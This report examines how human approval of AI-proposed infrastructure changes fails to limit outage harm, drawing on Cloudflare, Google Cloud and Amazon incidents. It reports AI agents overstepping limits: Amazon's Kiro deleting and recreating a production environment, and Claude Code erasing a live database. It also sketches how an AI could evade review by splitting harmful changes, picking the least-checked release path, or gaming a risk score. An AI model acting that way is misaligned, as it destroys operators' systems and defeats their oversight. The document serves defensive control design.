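# Human approval of AI-proposed code and infrastructure changes: what global outages show about its limits and the controls it needs

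## What a human approval covers and how fast an approved change spreads

Operators of large online services constantly release new code, adjust configuration, grant and withdraw access permissions, load new policy data, and add or remove servers. Any such alteration to a running service is a change. AI systems now write much of the code and configuration in these changes, and a common safeguard is to have a person approve each change before release. An approval here is a person's recorded decision that the change may go ahead.

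Human approval of changes predates AI-written code, and so does most of the evidence about it. Several companies have published detailed accounts of outages in which one change took down a service worldwide, in at least one case after colleagues had reviewed and approved it. Most of these accounts do not attribute the fault to AI-written code, but they are relevant to AI-proposed changes because those go through the same release process as any other change once someone approves them.

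### The life of a change

An engineer or an AI system first proposes a change. For program code, the proposal is usually a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the altered files before they go into the shared code. Companies that practise infrastructure as code can review changes to servers, networks and databases the same way, because engineers describe these systems in files and a tool creates, alters or deletes them to match.

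A reviewer normally reads a diff, which shows the lines that a change adds, removes or alters. It doesn't show the deployed state, meaning the software versions, data, permissions, load and spare capacity of the live system. Some faults appear only when the change runs in that system. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on trying out new software on a small part of a service, concedes that even a fully automated release process won't find every defect before real traffic arrives.

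After approval, automated tools typically build the software, test it and release it to the servers. Three intervals then matter:

- Propagation time runs from the release of the change until it is active everywhere it will go.
- Detection time runs from the first harm until someone or something recognises that there is a fault.
- Reversal time runs from that recognition until service is restored.

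*Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles* (Taylor, 2019) similarly separates time to detect from time to mitigate. The distinction is useful because each calls for a different remedy. Better monitoring shortens detection, and a quick way to restore the previous version shortens reversal. Human approval is finished before any of these periods begins.

### Three forms of approval

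Pull-request review is the form of human approval most programmers know. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes how it worked at Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors and filters the traffic. An ordinary software release there needed two rounds of human approval. An engineer submitted code, and if the automated build succeeded, reviewers looked at it. Once they approved, the tools built and tested the code again and opened a ticket, which a manager or technical lead also had to approve.

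A change board, or change advisory board, is a group that reviews changes proposed by other teams. Boards are common in finance. *Implementing technology change*, by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers over a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. The boards had approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports, and the regulator suggested that they might be acting more like flight control than a check on quality. In some firms the board had not rejected a single change, according to another law firm's summary, HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021).

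A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless, since teams may repair or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. But DORA, a research programme that studies how organisations deliver software, found no evidence that more formal outside review went with lower failure rates. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* adds that heavy approval processes tend to push teams towards larger, less frequent releases, which carry more risk, and it recommends peer review instead. These findings are associations, so they can't show how well a particular board would work.

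The newest form of approval is the per-command prompt. An AI agent, a program in which an AI model carries out a task by running commands itself, shows the operator a command and waits for them to allow or refuse it. The operator approves a single action, often without a second reviewer, and is often the same person who set the task. The prompt looks much the same whether the command lists the files in a folder or runs an infrastructure-as-code tool that replaces several hundred servers.

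### The claim that human pace is a limit

All three forms seem to offer the same reassurance, that AI can't alter a service faster than people can follow. The reasoning is that however fast an AI system writes changes, none takes effect until a person approves it, and a person can approve only so many in a day.

There is something to this. A required approval does cap the number of changes that start, and it gives somebody the chance to refuse a bad one. It also spaces changes out. If approvals come hours apart and monitoring finds faults within minutes, the harm from one bad change will usually show before the next change starts, and engineers will have fewer suspects to examine. (The spacing shrinks as AI output grows and approvals multiply.)

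The trouble is that the cap applies to the wrong quantity. Step by step, the objection runs as follows:

1. A person's working pace limits how many changes start in a given period.
2. Once a change has started, the release tools determine how far and how fast it spreads. The reviewer's pace plays no part in that.
3. The harm from a faulty change depends on how many users it reaches and how long it stays in place.
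4. Approval therefore puts no ceiling on the harm from any one change, and a single change may be enough to take down the whole service.

Cloudflare's outage of 2 July 2019 is a clear example because the human approval is on record. The change was a new rule for the company's web application firewall, which blocks attacks on customers' websites. The team had handled 476 change requests for such rules in the previous 60 days, or about eight a day, a manageable pace for human reviewers. According to Graham-Cumming, an engineer merged the approved pull request at 13:31 UTC, the automated tests passed, and at 13:42 the tools released the rule to the whole network. The rule contained a text-matching pattern that used up the processing power of the machines handling web traffic. Cloudflare reported at the time that traffic fell by 82% at the worst point.

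Graham-Cumming told The Register (2019) about the pull request "getting approved by other humans" before it entered the automated build. According to his own account, everyone had followed the process correctly up to the release. The company wanted to respond to new attacks quickly, so its procedure for firewall rules, unlike the one for ordinary software, allowed an immediate worldwide release.

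Cloudflare's distribution system typically put a change on every machine worldwide within 2.29 seconds at the 99th percentile. The first alert came three minutes after the faulty rule was released, when the rule had been on every machine for nearly all of that time.

### A rough formula for harm

A simple approximation makes the objection easier to work with:

harm = reach × (detection time + reversal time)

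Reach, which engineers call the "blast radius", is the share of users or machines that a change can affect if it is faulty. The result is measured in minutes of full outage, so a fault that cuts off 20% of users for ten minutes counts as two minutes. The formula treats reach as constant, but in practice it grows as a change spreads and shrinks as repairs take hold. The formula also treats all affected users as equally badly off and omits damage that outlasts the repair, such as lost data.

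Google's engineers use similar arithmetic in *The Calculus of Service Availability* for a service meant to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. Failures in five services it depends on use up 26 of those minutes, leaving 27. The engineers expect one complete outage a year and three smaller ones, each confined to one of five independent sections of the service. Together these count as 1 + (3 × 0.2) = 1.6 full outages, so each may last about 17 minutes. That allows two minutes for monitoring to raise the alarm, five for the on-call engineer to start work, and ten for the remedy.

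That example assumes that the operators release every change to one section at a time. Suppose they release the same number of changes, reviewed just as carefully, everywhere at once, and all four outages are complete. The allowance falls to 27 ÷ 4, or 6.75 minutes per outage. The alarm and the engineer's response take seven minutes, so there is no time left to fix anything.

The same engineers list three ways to make a service more reliable: fewer outages, narrower outages and faster recovery. Approval mostly helps with the first. It can reduce the number of changes and, when reviewers spot faults, the proportion that are faulty. How widely an outage spreads and how quickly the service recovers depend on the release system, unless the reviewer also has a say in how the release proceeds.

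A faulty change reaches every machine before operators can respond when it spreads faster than monitoring detects it. Suppose a change spreads through a network at a steady rate, harms each machine it reaches, and is recognised as faulty after three minutes. If it takes ten hours to reach every machine, it has reached 0.5% of them by then. If it takes three seconds, the whole network is already broken. This is the main reason for staged release, which sends a change to a small group of machines first and widens the group only while measurements stay normal.

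Slow propagation, though, limits damage only if an automatic control or an engineer stops the release when an alarm fires. Otherwise, a faulty change released over ten hours will still reach every system.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

The largest recent example began with a change that most reviewers would probably have welcomed. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that engineers were adjusting permissions in a database cluster (a group of machines that share one database). Users already had implicit access to certain underlying tables. The change made that access explicit so that the company could set finer limits and prevent one user's bad query from affecting others. The engineers deployed it at 11:05 UTC.

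Cloudflare's bot-detection system depended on the old behaviour. It scores incoming requests by how likely they are to come from a bot, using a machine-learning model and a "feature file" that lists the traits the model uses. A program rebuilt this file every five minutes by querying for the columns of a particular table, but the query did not specify which database the table was in. Before the permission change, the results covered only one database. Afterwards they also included the underlying copies, so the list contained duplicate rows.

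The software that handles customer traffic had reserved memory for at most 200 features and normally used about 60. Prince writes that the rows more than doubled and that the bad file held more than 200 features, but he gives no final count. Doubling 60 would give only 120, well under the limit. The newer version of the software checked the file's size and had no way to handle a file over the limit except to stop, so visitors to customers' websites got error pages. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked real visitors.

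These faults were latent defects, already in the released software but harmless until particular conditions arose. A reviewer reading a diff of the permission change would have had to know about a query in one program and a memory limit in another to see the danger. Prince does not describe how Cloudflare reviewed the change, so it is unknown whether any reviewer read such a diff. The outage is therefore much stronger evidence about how changes spread than about what reviewers miss.

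The engineers were updating the database cluster part by part, and the five-minute query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. But each new file, good or bad, went rapidly to the entire network. If a tenth of the cluster had the new permissions and the query was equally likely to run on any part, about one rebuild in ten would produce a bad file, and that file would go to every machine. The gradual rollout therefore made bad files less frequent at first but did not limit how far each one spread. There was time for roughly forty rebuilds between 11:05 and 14:24, when the team stopped the process. Nobody was approving the files, even if a person had carefully approved the permission change.

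The alternation between good and bad files also confused the engineers looking for the cause. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside the network, describes a test that could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack. The company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down at the same time by coincidence, making an attack seem more likely.

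Prince's timeline gives these intervals:

| Interval | Time (UTC) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Permission change to first customer errors | 11:05 to 11:28 | 23 |
| First errors to detection by an automated test | 11:28 to 11:31 | 3 |
| Detection to confidence about the cause | 11:31 to 13:37 | 126 |
| Confidence about the cause to the main repair | 13:37 to 14:30 | 53 |

Detection time was three minutes and reversal time was 179, most of it spent on diagnosis. With reach at 100%, the formula gives 182 minutes of full outage, about three and a half years' downtime allowance for a service that aims for 99.99% availability. These times are uncertain because the sources disagree. Prince's text says the failures started at 11:20, which would make detection time 11 minutes and the total 190. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan that followed a month later, says the outage lasted about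 two hours and ten minutes and doesn't explain the difference.

The figure of 182 is also an upper estimate. The bad file went to all machines, but not every customer depended on the bot-scoring component, and a partial workaround at 13:05 reduced the damage. However, the formula counts time only up to the main repair, and some services did not return to normal until 17:06.

Instant detection would have saved only three minutes out of 182. Limiting a bad file to 1% of machines would have reduced the harm to the equivalent of less than two minutes of full outage, or about two minutes even if detection had taken half an hour. Slowing the spread alone would have helped much less. If each file had taken an hour to spread, it would have been on about 5% of machines when the alarm went off, but the team took almost three more hours to stop the files, so the release would also have needed a control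 that halted it automatically.

Cloudflare's diagnosis is similar. It released software to employees first and then to growing groups of customers, and its system could reverse a release automatically. Configuration changes skipped these stages and reached 90% of servers within seconds. The company found the same gap behind a second outage on 5 December, and made controlled release of configuration the most important part of its plan.

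Cloudflare's later post *Code Orange* (2026) gives some reason to think review can prevent outages. It reports that most internal configuration changes now go out progressively, and it describes new coding rules that AI reviewers check. One rule forbids the instruction that made the software stop in November. The company argues that if such rules had been in force earlier, both outages would have been "rejected merge requests instead of global incidents." This is plausible, but the company made the claim in hindsight, when it knew which instruction to forbid. The claim also concerns review of the code that crashed, not review of the permission change, which contained no such instruction.

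Slower spread limited the reach of a Cloudflare outage on 20 February 2026. A change to the way Cloudflare managed customers' own internet addresses began to withdraw those addresses from the network, so visitors could no longer reach the services behind them. The withdrawal was gradual, and engineers noticed and reverted the change after about 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks, roughly a quarter, had been withdrawn. The incident still lasted six hours and seven minutes, most of which went into restoring the old settings.

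### How far the comparison with AI-proposed changes goes

The timing argument applies fairly directly to AI-proposed changes. Cloudflare's distribution system would have delivered the 2019 firewall rule in the same few seconds if an AI system had written it. The argument holds even if AI-written changes are no worse than human ones, because some approved changes will be faulty, as many human-written ones already have been. If AI systems propose many more changes and the proportion of faulty ones stays the same, operators should expect more faults to spread through fast distribution systems.

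Nobody can work out from these outage accounts what share of harmful changes human approval stops, because a change that a reviewer refused causes no outage and rarely gets a public report. The outages also don't show how often AI-proposed changes are faulty, or whether a person reads an AI system's diff as closely as a colleague's. Cloudflare is also unusual because it built its network to update everywhere in seconds. An organisation that takes days to release a change has more time to notice a fault.

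A more serious gap in this evidence is that it covers only accidents. Nobody had disguised the faulty lines to get them past a reviewer, or interfered with the alarms or the repair. An AI system that tried to get a harmful change approved might split it across several innocent-looking diffs, or choose the release path with the fewest checks. Accidents can't be used to estimate how often reviewers would catch that. Detection would probably also take longer than it did in these outages. Monitoring picked up the faults of 2019 and November 2025 in about three minutes because websites stopped working. A change that quietly widened an access permission or copied data out of the company might cause no errors, and the formula would then put the harm at zero because it counts only lost service.

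## Deciding which changes need a person's approval

An organisation has to decide which changes a person should review, because a reviewer who must approve every spelling correction has less attention left for the change that could take down the network. The formula in the previous section suggests choosing these changes by potential harm, which depends on reach, detection time and reversal time. Now that AI systems write so many changes, an obvious alternative is to have a person approve whatever AI proposes, but authorship is not a factor in the formula.

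Authorship may still affect how often changes are faulty. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis of 470 open-source pull requests in which AI-written code had about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code. The analysis came from CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, and most such issues never cause an outage. If AI-written changes did fail 1.7 times as often, expected harm would rise by 70%, whereas releasing a faulty change to all users instead of 1% of them multiplies the harm by 100. Authorship might justify a second look in a borderline case, but the number of users a change reaches is a better first criterion for deciding whether it needs approval.

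The "AI-assisted" label is also becoming less useful for telling changes apart, because a rule for AI-assisted changes will soon cover nearly all changes at companies that rely heavily on AI. Anthropic told Nolan that AI generated between 70% and 90% of its code. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) includes a memo to Amazon's engineers predicting that "AI will be at the center of software engineering practice".

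### Sorting by reach, spread and reversal

Three properties of a change are better guides: how many users or machines it could harm, how quickly it would reach them, and how long it would take to undo. The table applies them to six invented changes at an online shop. The assignments are judgements, and another organisation could reasonably choose differently.

| Change | Reach if faulty | Time to spread | Time to undo | Approver | Release route |
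|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction on a help page | Readers of one page | Minutes | Minutes | Nobody; automated checks only | Direct |
| Ten more servers for a busy service | One service and its costs | Minutes | Minutes | Nobody below a spending cap; the service's owner above it | Direct |
| New code for the checkout page | All shoppers | Hours, in stages | Minutes | A colleague who knows the checkout | Staged release |
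| Wider database permission for one program | Everything that relies on the database | Seconds | Minutes, but nobody can recall copied data | The data's owner | One part of the database first, then the rest |
| Policy record that every server reads | All users | Seconds, unless the tools slow it | Minutes | The record's owner and an engineer who runs the release system | Staged release, with no direct path |
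| Deletion of a customer database | All customers | Seconds | Hours from a backup, otherwise never | Two people, including the data's owner | Block access first, delete after a waiting period |

The approver and the release route need separate columns because the release route affects how much damage a fault does, however good the reviewer is. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that monitoring takes five minutes to detect a fault and engineers take ten to reverse it. A faulty policy record released everywhere at once causes 15 minutes of full outage. If the release stops at a trial group of 1%, the same record causes the equivalent of 0.15 minutes of full outage.

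If a change deletes a database, and the deletion takes five minutes to detect and eight hours to restore from a backup, the outage lasts 485 minutes. Instant detection would shorten it by only five minutes. Human approval is therefore most valuable where reversal is slow or impossible, because controls that act after release can prevent little of the harm. For a change with wide reach and quick reversal, most of the protection comes from how the change is released.

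The release tools should assign each change a class based on what it touches, and put anything they don't recognise in a strict class. If the proposer chose the class, a hurried engineer or an AI agent could describe a change to a policy record as a text correction. For the same reason, changes to the rules that assign classes belong in the strictest class.

People can still sort a change wrongly when they don't know what depends on it. Cloudflare's permission change of November 2025 would belong in the fourth row, and its engineers did follow that row's release route. But anyone who considered only the database when sorting the change would still have missed the feature file that went to every machine, so sorting also has to account for whatever uses a change's results.

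### The Kiro outage of December 2025

A December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, shows how much depends on permissions. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper described a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes. The agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment."

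The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. Employees described another incident, involving the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

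Amazon responded with a public post that blamed user error. It said the cause was a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before any action.

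The post called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then said that this event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, according to an update to the news site GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. So Amazon was objecting to which part of the company the newspaper had linked to the event.

The two accounts of the December outage are easier to reconcile than the tone of the exchange suggests. Amazon doesn't deny in its post that Kiro made the change, and it calls the interruption brief without giving a duration. The outage required both an agent that chose a destructive repair and a role that allowed it. With a narrower role, the attempt would have ended in an error message. Amazon's explanation is more useful for designing controls, because a company can narrow a role in advance but can't be sure what an agent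 will choose.

It gives less reason to trust prompts, because Kiro was set by default to ask before acting and the environment still went down. The senior employee's remark suggests that the engineers had switched the prompts off, though this is not explicit in either account.

AWS responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live service. That rule applies whether or not an AI tool is involved, so it would also cover a person who deleted the same environment by hand.

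### The retail outages of March 2026

A few weeks later the dispute moved to Amazon's retail site, which had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In the worst incident, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their account pages for about six hours. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, and Amazon at the time blamed "a software code deployment", as Rogelberg (2026) notes in *'Proceed with caution'*.

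Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, devoted a weekly operations meeting on 10 March to the outages. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that the note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which best practices and safeguards were "not yet fully established". The Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and somebody had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the later one before the meeting. They may have done so because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing, and the deletion alone doesn't show which.

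The same reporting said that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Amazon rejected this in a second post, on 11 March. It made these claims:

- Only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code.
- In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.
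- Amazon had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.
- AWS had no part in the incidents.

The post adds that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions, but doesn't say which.

Treadwell did announce tighter controls, according to a Business Insider report relayed in The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail site. Engineers would have to document these changes more thoroughly and get additional approvals. That rule sorts changes by the importance of the system they affect. Amazon could therefore have added approvals for everyone who works on the checkout, for example, and still truthfully denied that it had a new rule for engineers who use AI.

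Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports a narrower version of the denial, in which Amazon says it is inaccurate that these engineers need senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change. Under that wording, some changes could still require sign-off. The public statements don't show how much of the reported rule ever existed.

By Amazon's account, only one of the incidents involved AI, and it involved no AI-written code, so a review limited to such code would have missed it. Amazon also says in its post that its systems allowed the engineer's error "to have broader impact than it should have". Better advice from the AI tool would not have fixed that weakness, and the next mistake could also have spread too far.

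### What a senior reviewer adds

There is a reasonable case for requiring sign-off from senior engineers, whether or not Amazon adopted that rule. Experienced engineers tend to know things about a system that a diff doesn't show. David Loker of CodeRabbit told Nolan about AI-generated code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about his company's system. He said it might have passed a quick review and would have crashed the live database. An engineer who had worked on that database for years would have been more likely to notice the problem.

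Requiring approval takes up the time of senior engineers, whom an organisation can least spare. In a July 2025 survey by Fastly, which sells network and security services, senior engineers reported releasing nearly 2.5 times as much AI-generated code as junior ones. Nearly 30% of the seniors said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved, against 17% of juniors. These are self-reports from a vendor's survey, and the juniors may simply have noticed fewer of the faults. Still, a sign-off rule would also send the juniors' output to the same seniors, and there are only so many reviewers. A later section covers how they cope with volume.

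Quinn (2026), a consultant on AWS costs, objects in the sharply critical column *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that mandatory peer review depends on the people Amazon has been laying off. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, and several engineers told the Financial Times that they were handling more urgent incidents as a result, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more disruptions.

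The reported rule also fits the known cases poorly. The accounts of the Kiro outage don't give the engineer's rank, and a senior engineer working with an agent would not have needed anyone's approval under the rule. AWS's peer-review rule closes that gap because it depends on access to the live service rather than rank. In the March incident, a senior reviewer would have helped only if they knew the wiki was out of date.

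Seniority here is a proxy for knowledge of the affected system. An organisation can ask for that knowledge directly, which is why the table names owners. A junior engineer who maintains the checkout every day may be a better judge of a checkout change than a senior engineer from another team. But choosing the right approver doesn't help if they don't read the change. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether."

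### Permissions that hold when nobody is reading

Nolan describes the case of Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation couldn't tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. The agent erased the live system, including a database that held years of course material. AWS support staff helped him recover the data. Grigorev concluded that he had trusted the agent too much, and that letting it both write the changes and carry them out had removed the usual checks that could have prevented the deletion.

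A prompt before each command might have saved him, but only if he had recognised that the deletion targeted the live database. If the agent's role doesn't include permission to delete live databases, the system refuses the command however tired or trusting the operator is.

The usual mistake is to run the agent under the operator's own role, as AWS reportedly did. The operator may need broad permissions for rare emergencies, and the agent then holds them during every routine task. It is safer to give the agent its own role. That role might allow it to read the live configuration, make any change in a test environment and prepare changes to the live service. A separate release tool would apply the prepared changes after they receive the approval their class requires. The agent should not be able to change its own role or record an approval.

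For the deletion in the table's last row, the agent could write the request, but two people would still have to approve it. If an operator wants to let the agent make small live repairs unattended, the role can allow only those repairs, on one service. Setting the role in advance limits what the agent can change, whatever it later proposes.

Narrow permissions have three main weaknesses:

1. People configure them and get them wrong. Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage is that a role was broader than anyone expected.
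2. They restrict kinds of action and can't judge content. A role that lets an agent edit firewall rules permits a good rule and a disastrous one alike.
3. They don't bind a person who acts on an agent's advice. Amazon's account of the March incident describes exactly this, and the agent there needed no write permission at all.

Restricting an agent's permissions slows work down, because an agent that is often refused is less useful. Its operator will also be tempted to widen its role. Even so, these restrictions are probably the best first control for agents. They work against accidents and against an agent that is trying to do harm, provided that the agent can't get a more powerful role.

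### Research on formal approval

If a second approver is good, a committee might seem better still. The main evidence against this comes from the DORA research programme, whose name originally stood for DevOps Research and Assessment. (The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has the same abbreviation and is unrelated. It appears below as "the EU Act".)

The programme's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* drew on an online survey of nearly 1,000 people who work in or around software. Respondents described how their organisation approved changes and reported how often their team released software, how long a change took to go live, how quickly it restored service after a failure, and what share of changes failed. The researchers grouped respondents by these delivery measures and tested statistically which practices were associated with better results.

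Respondents whose significant changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a change board or a senior manager, were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. In the same survey, formal outside review was not associated with lower failure rates, as the previous section mentioned.

*Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) compared four arrangements: outside approval for every change, outside approval for high-risk changes only, peer review, and no approval process. Teams with peer review or no approval process performed better, and teams that needed outside approval for every change performed worse. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes had no correlation with performance, which complicates the case for sorting changes by risk.

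The surveys are decent evidence against sending ordinary changes to a distant committee, but much weaker evidence on whether two informed people should approve the deletion of a database. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks and referrals, so the sample isn't random, and respondents estimated their own failure rates. Causation could also run the other way, since an organisation that has suffered bad outages may add a change board in response. Finally, the failure rate is the percentage of changes that fail, regardless of how widely each failure spreads. A board that stopped one worldwide outage a year but let every minor fault through would barely alter it.

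### Scoring the risk of each change

Fixed classes treat all checkout changes alike, although some are much more likely to fail than others. Meta has published a way to estimate the risk of each diff instead. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), Abreu, Murali, Rigby and colleagues trained models on past diffs, including some that had caused severe faults affecting users. The models score each new diff, and the release system can hold back the highest-scoring ones for more scrutiny.

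Holding back a random 10% of diffs would catch about 10% of the severe faults. A simple statistical model caught 27.9% of the severe faults in the 10% of diffs it rated riskiest. The best language models caught 1.52 times as many, or about 42%. By that figure, a diff in the riskiest 10% was between six and seven times as likely to cause a severe fault as one outside it.

This is a real gain for a reviewer with limited time, but about 58% of the severe faults came from diffs that the system would have let through. The simple model had to hold back half of all diffs to catch 84.6% of the severe faults. A risk score can direct reviewers' attention, but the changes that aren't held back still need staged release and quick reversal.

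A score also estimates only how likely a severe fault is, not whether engineers can undo it. An organisation could multiply the score by a rating of how hard the fault would be to undo. A simpler option is to add an approver when the score is high, but never remove one from changes in the table's last two rows when it is low. This option is safer for AI-written changes, because models trained on past human-written diffs may score them wrongly, and an agent that could see its score might reword or split a change until the score fell.

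### What the rules require

Some organisations must keep approval even for trivial changes. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 9 requires these firms to have documented change management procedures, based on "a risk assessment approach", which ensure that all changes to their information systems are recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified. Article 17 of the more detailed Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774 requires mechanisms to keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them. It also requires fall-back procedures and a process for emergency changes.

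PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, applies to organisations that handle card data. Requirement 6.5.1 of version 4.0.1 calls for a reason for each change to a live system, a record of its security impact, testing, documented approval "by authorized parties", and procedures for returning to a secure state after a failure. If a company manually reviews its own software, someone other than the code's author must do the review, and management must approve the change before release (Requirement 6.2.3.1).

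Neither set of rules requires a change board, and the EU Act's reference to risk assessment leaves room for sorting changes by risk. For changes in the table's first two rows, a regulated firm might approve each category in advance, record every change automatically and keep the approval under review. The firm's supervisor or auditor would have to judge whether this meets the requirement that changes be "approved".

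Approval through per-command prompts is hardly independent, because the engineer who approves the agent's commands also requested the change and is helping to implement it. The card standard raises a similar problem over who counts as the author of AI-written code. If the AI system is the author, the engineer who asked for the code could review it alone. Treating that engineer as the author is the safer reading, because someone else must then review the code.

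## Checking a change against the running system

Even a well-chosen approver usually judges a change from a diff, which does not show the deployed state. A careful reviewer can therefore find every line correct and still approve a change that takes the service down.

This seems to be the usual pattern for configuration changes. In *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020) draw on their analysis of hundreds of incidents triggered by such changes. They say typing errors and other trivial mistakes are rarely the cause, because companies already review and validate the changes. More often, a valid setting exposes a fault in the program that reads it or breaks an unwritten rule. They think reviewing the changed values can hardly detect these faults.

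### What a diff leaves out

At least four things that matter are missing from a diff:

- Other programs that read the altered data, such as the query that began returning duplicate rows after Cloudflare's permission change of November 2025.
- Limits set elsewhere, such as the memory limit that the query's longer results then exceeded.
- Code that has never run. A released program can contain instructions that nothing has triggered yet, and a change to its settings or data may trigger them for the first time.
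- Differences between the recorded and the real infrastructure. Someone may have added a server by hand, or the infrastructure-as-code tool may have lost track of what it created.

Sun and colleagues give an example of untested code from Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large amounts of data. In a one-word change, an administrator switched a security setting from "false" to "true" so that the program would check whether users were authorised. Both values are valid, and most reviewers would welcome the stricter one. But the new value made the program run code with an unknown bug, and the failure appeared only later, when someone refreshed a queue of waiting requests.

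### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Google Cloud's outage of June 2025 came from two changes made two weeks apart. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report in full on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Google doesn't mention AI-written code in the report.

Requests to Google Cloud pass through a program called Service Control, which checks that the customer is authorised and within their usage quota. Each region runs its own copy, which reads policies from a regional database. Google copies policy data between regions almost instantly, so that quotas are the same everywhere.

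On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks and released it region by region. The faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a new policy record with some fields unintentionally blank entered the database and reached every region within seconds. Service Control tried to use a missing value, crashed, restarted, read the same record and crashed again.

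A reviewer's best chance to prevent the outage was on 29 May. Google names two omissions in the new code. It had no proper error handling, so a missing value stopped the whole program. It also had no feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code for a few projects or regions at a time. A reviewer could have noticed both without knowing anything about the live system. But they would have had to ask what happens when a field is blank, and the diff gave them little reason to do so if policy records were normally complete. Google doesn't describe how it reviewed the code.

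During the regional release, the usual measurements would have shown healthy regions throughout. A count of how many times the new code had run would have been more useful. For the part that failed, that count was zero, so the release had not tested it.

By 12 June, the danger was harder to see. A reviewer of the policy record might have noticed the blank fields if the display showed them, but in many systems a blank field means "use the default". To recognise that these were dangerous, the reviewer would have needed to know about two-week-old code in the program that read the record.

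Perhaps no one reviewed the change at this point. Google initially blamed an "invalid automated quota update" in a preliminary statement preserved in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. In its final report, Google didn't say who or what wrote the record, or whether anyone approved it. Google did freeze "manual policy pushes" after the outage, so people had been making at least some policy changes by hand.

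The rapid copying between regions would not have appeared in either diff, because it was part of how the database already worked and neither change altered it. A reviewer could have known about it only from familiarity with the system or from a note that the release tools attached to the record.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had prepared a kill switch for the new checks, and it took effect everywhere within about 40 minutes. Some larger regions took longer to recover, up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one case, because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database.

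Google says a feature flag would have let it catch the fault in staging, before customers were affected. That is plausible if someone had tried the new kind of policy while the flag was on only for internal projects. If nobody had, engineers might have seen two weeks without errors, turned the flag on everywhere, and had the same outage on 12 June. A flag limits how much of the service can run new code, but engineers still need to run that code before they turn the flag on everywhere.

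The company also promised to spread global data gradually and to make Service Control "fail open", meaning that requests would still go through if a check broke. Failing open is sensible for quotas, since a few customers exceeding their limits for an hour does less harm than a worldwide outage. It could be worse than the outage if the broken check controls who may read a customer's files.

### The Terraform deletion of February 2026

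In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes letting Claude Code run Terraform, an infrastructure-as-code tool, and losing the course platform mentioned in the previous section. The loss did not require a faulty line in any file.

Terraform records the real resources it manages in a state file. The command `terraform plan` compares the infrastructure files with the state file and the resources listed in it, then shows what Terraform would create, alter or delete. `terraform apply` makes those changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes the resources listed in the state file. The same commands have different effects if the state file is missing or describes other infrastructure.

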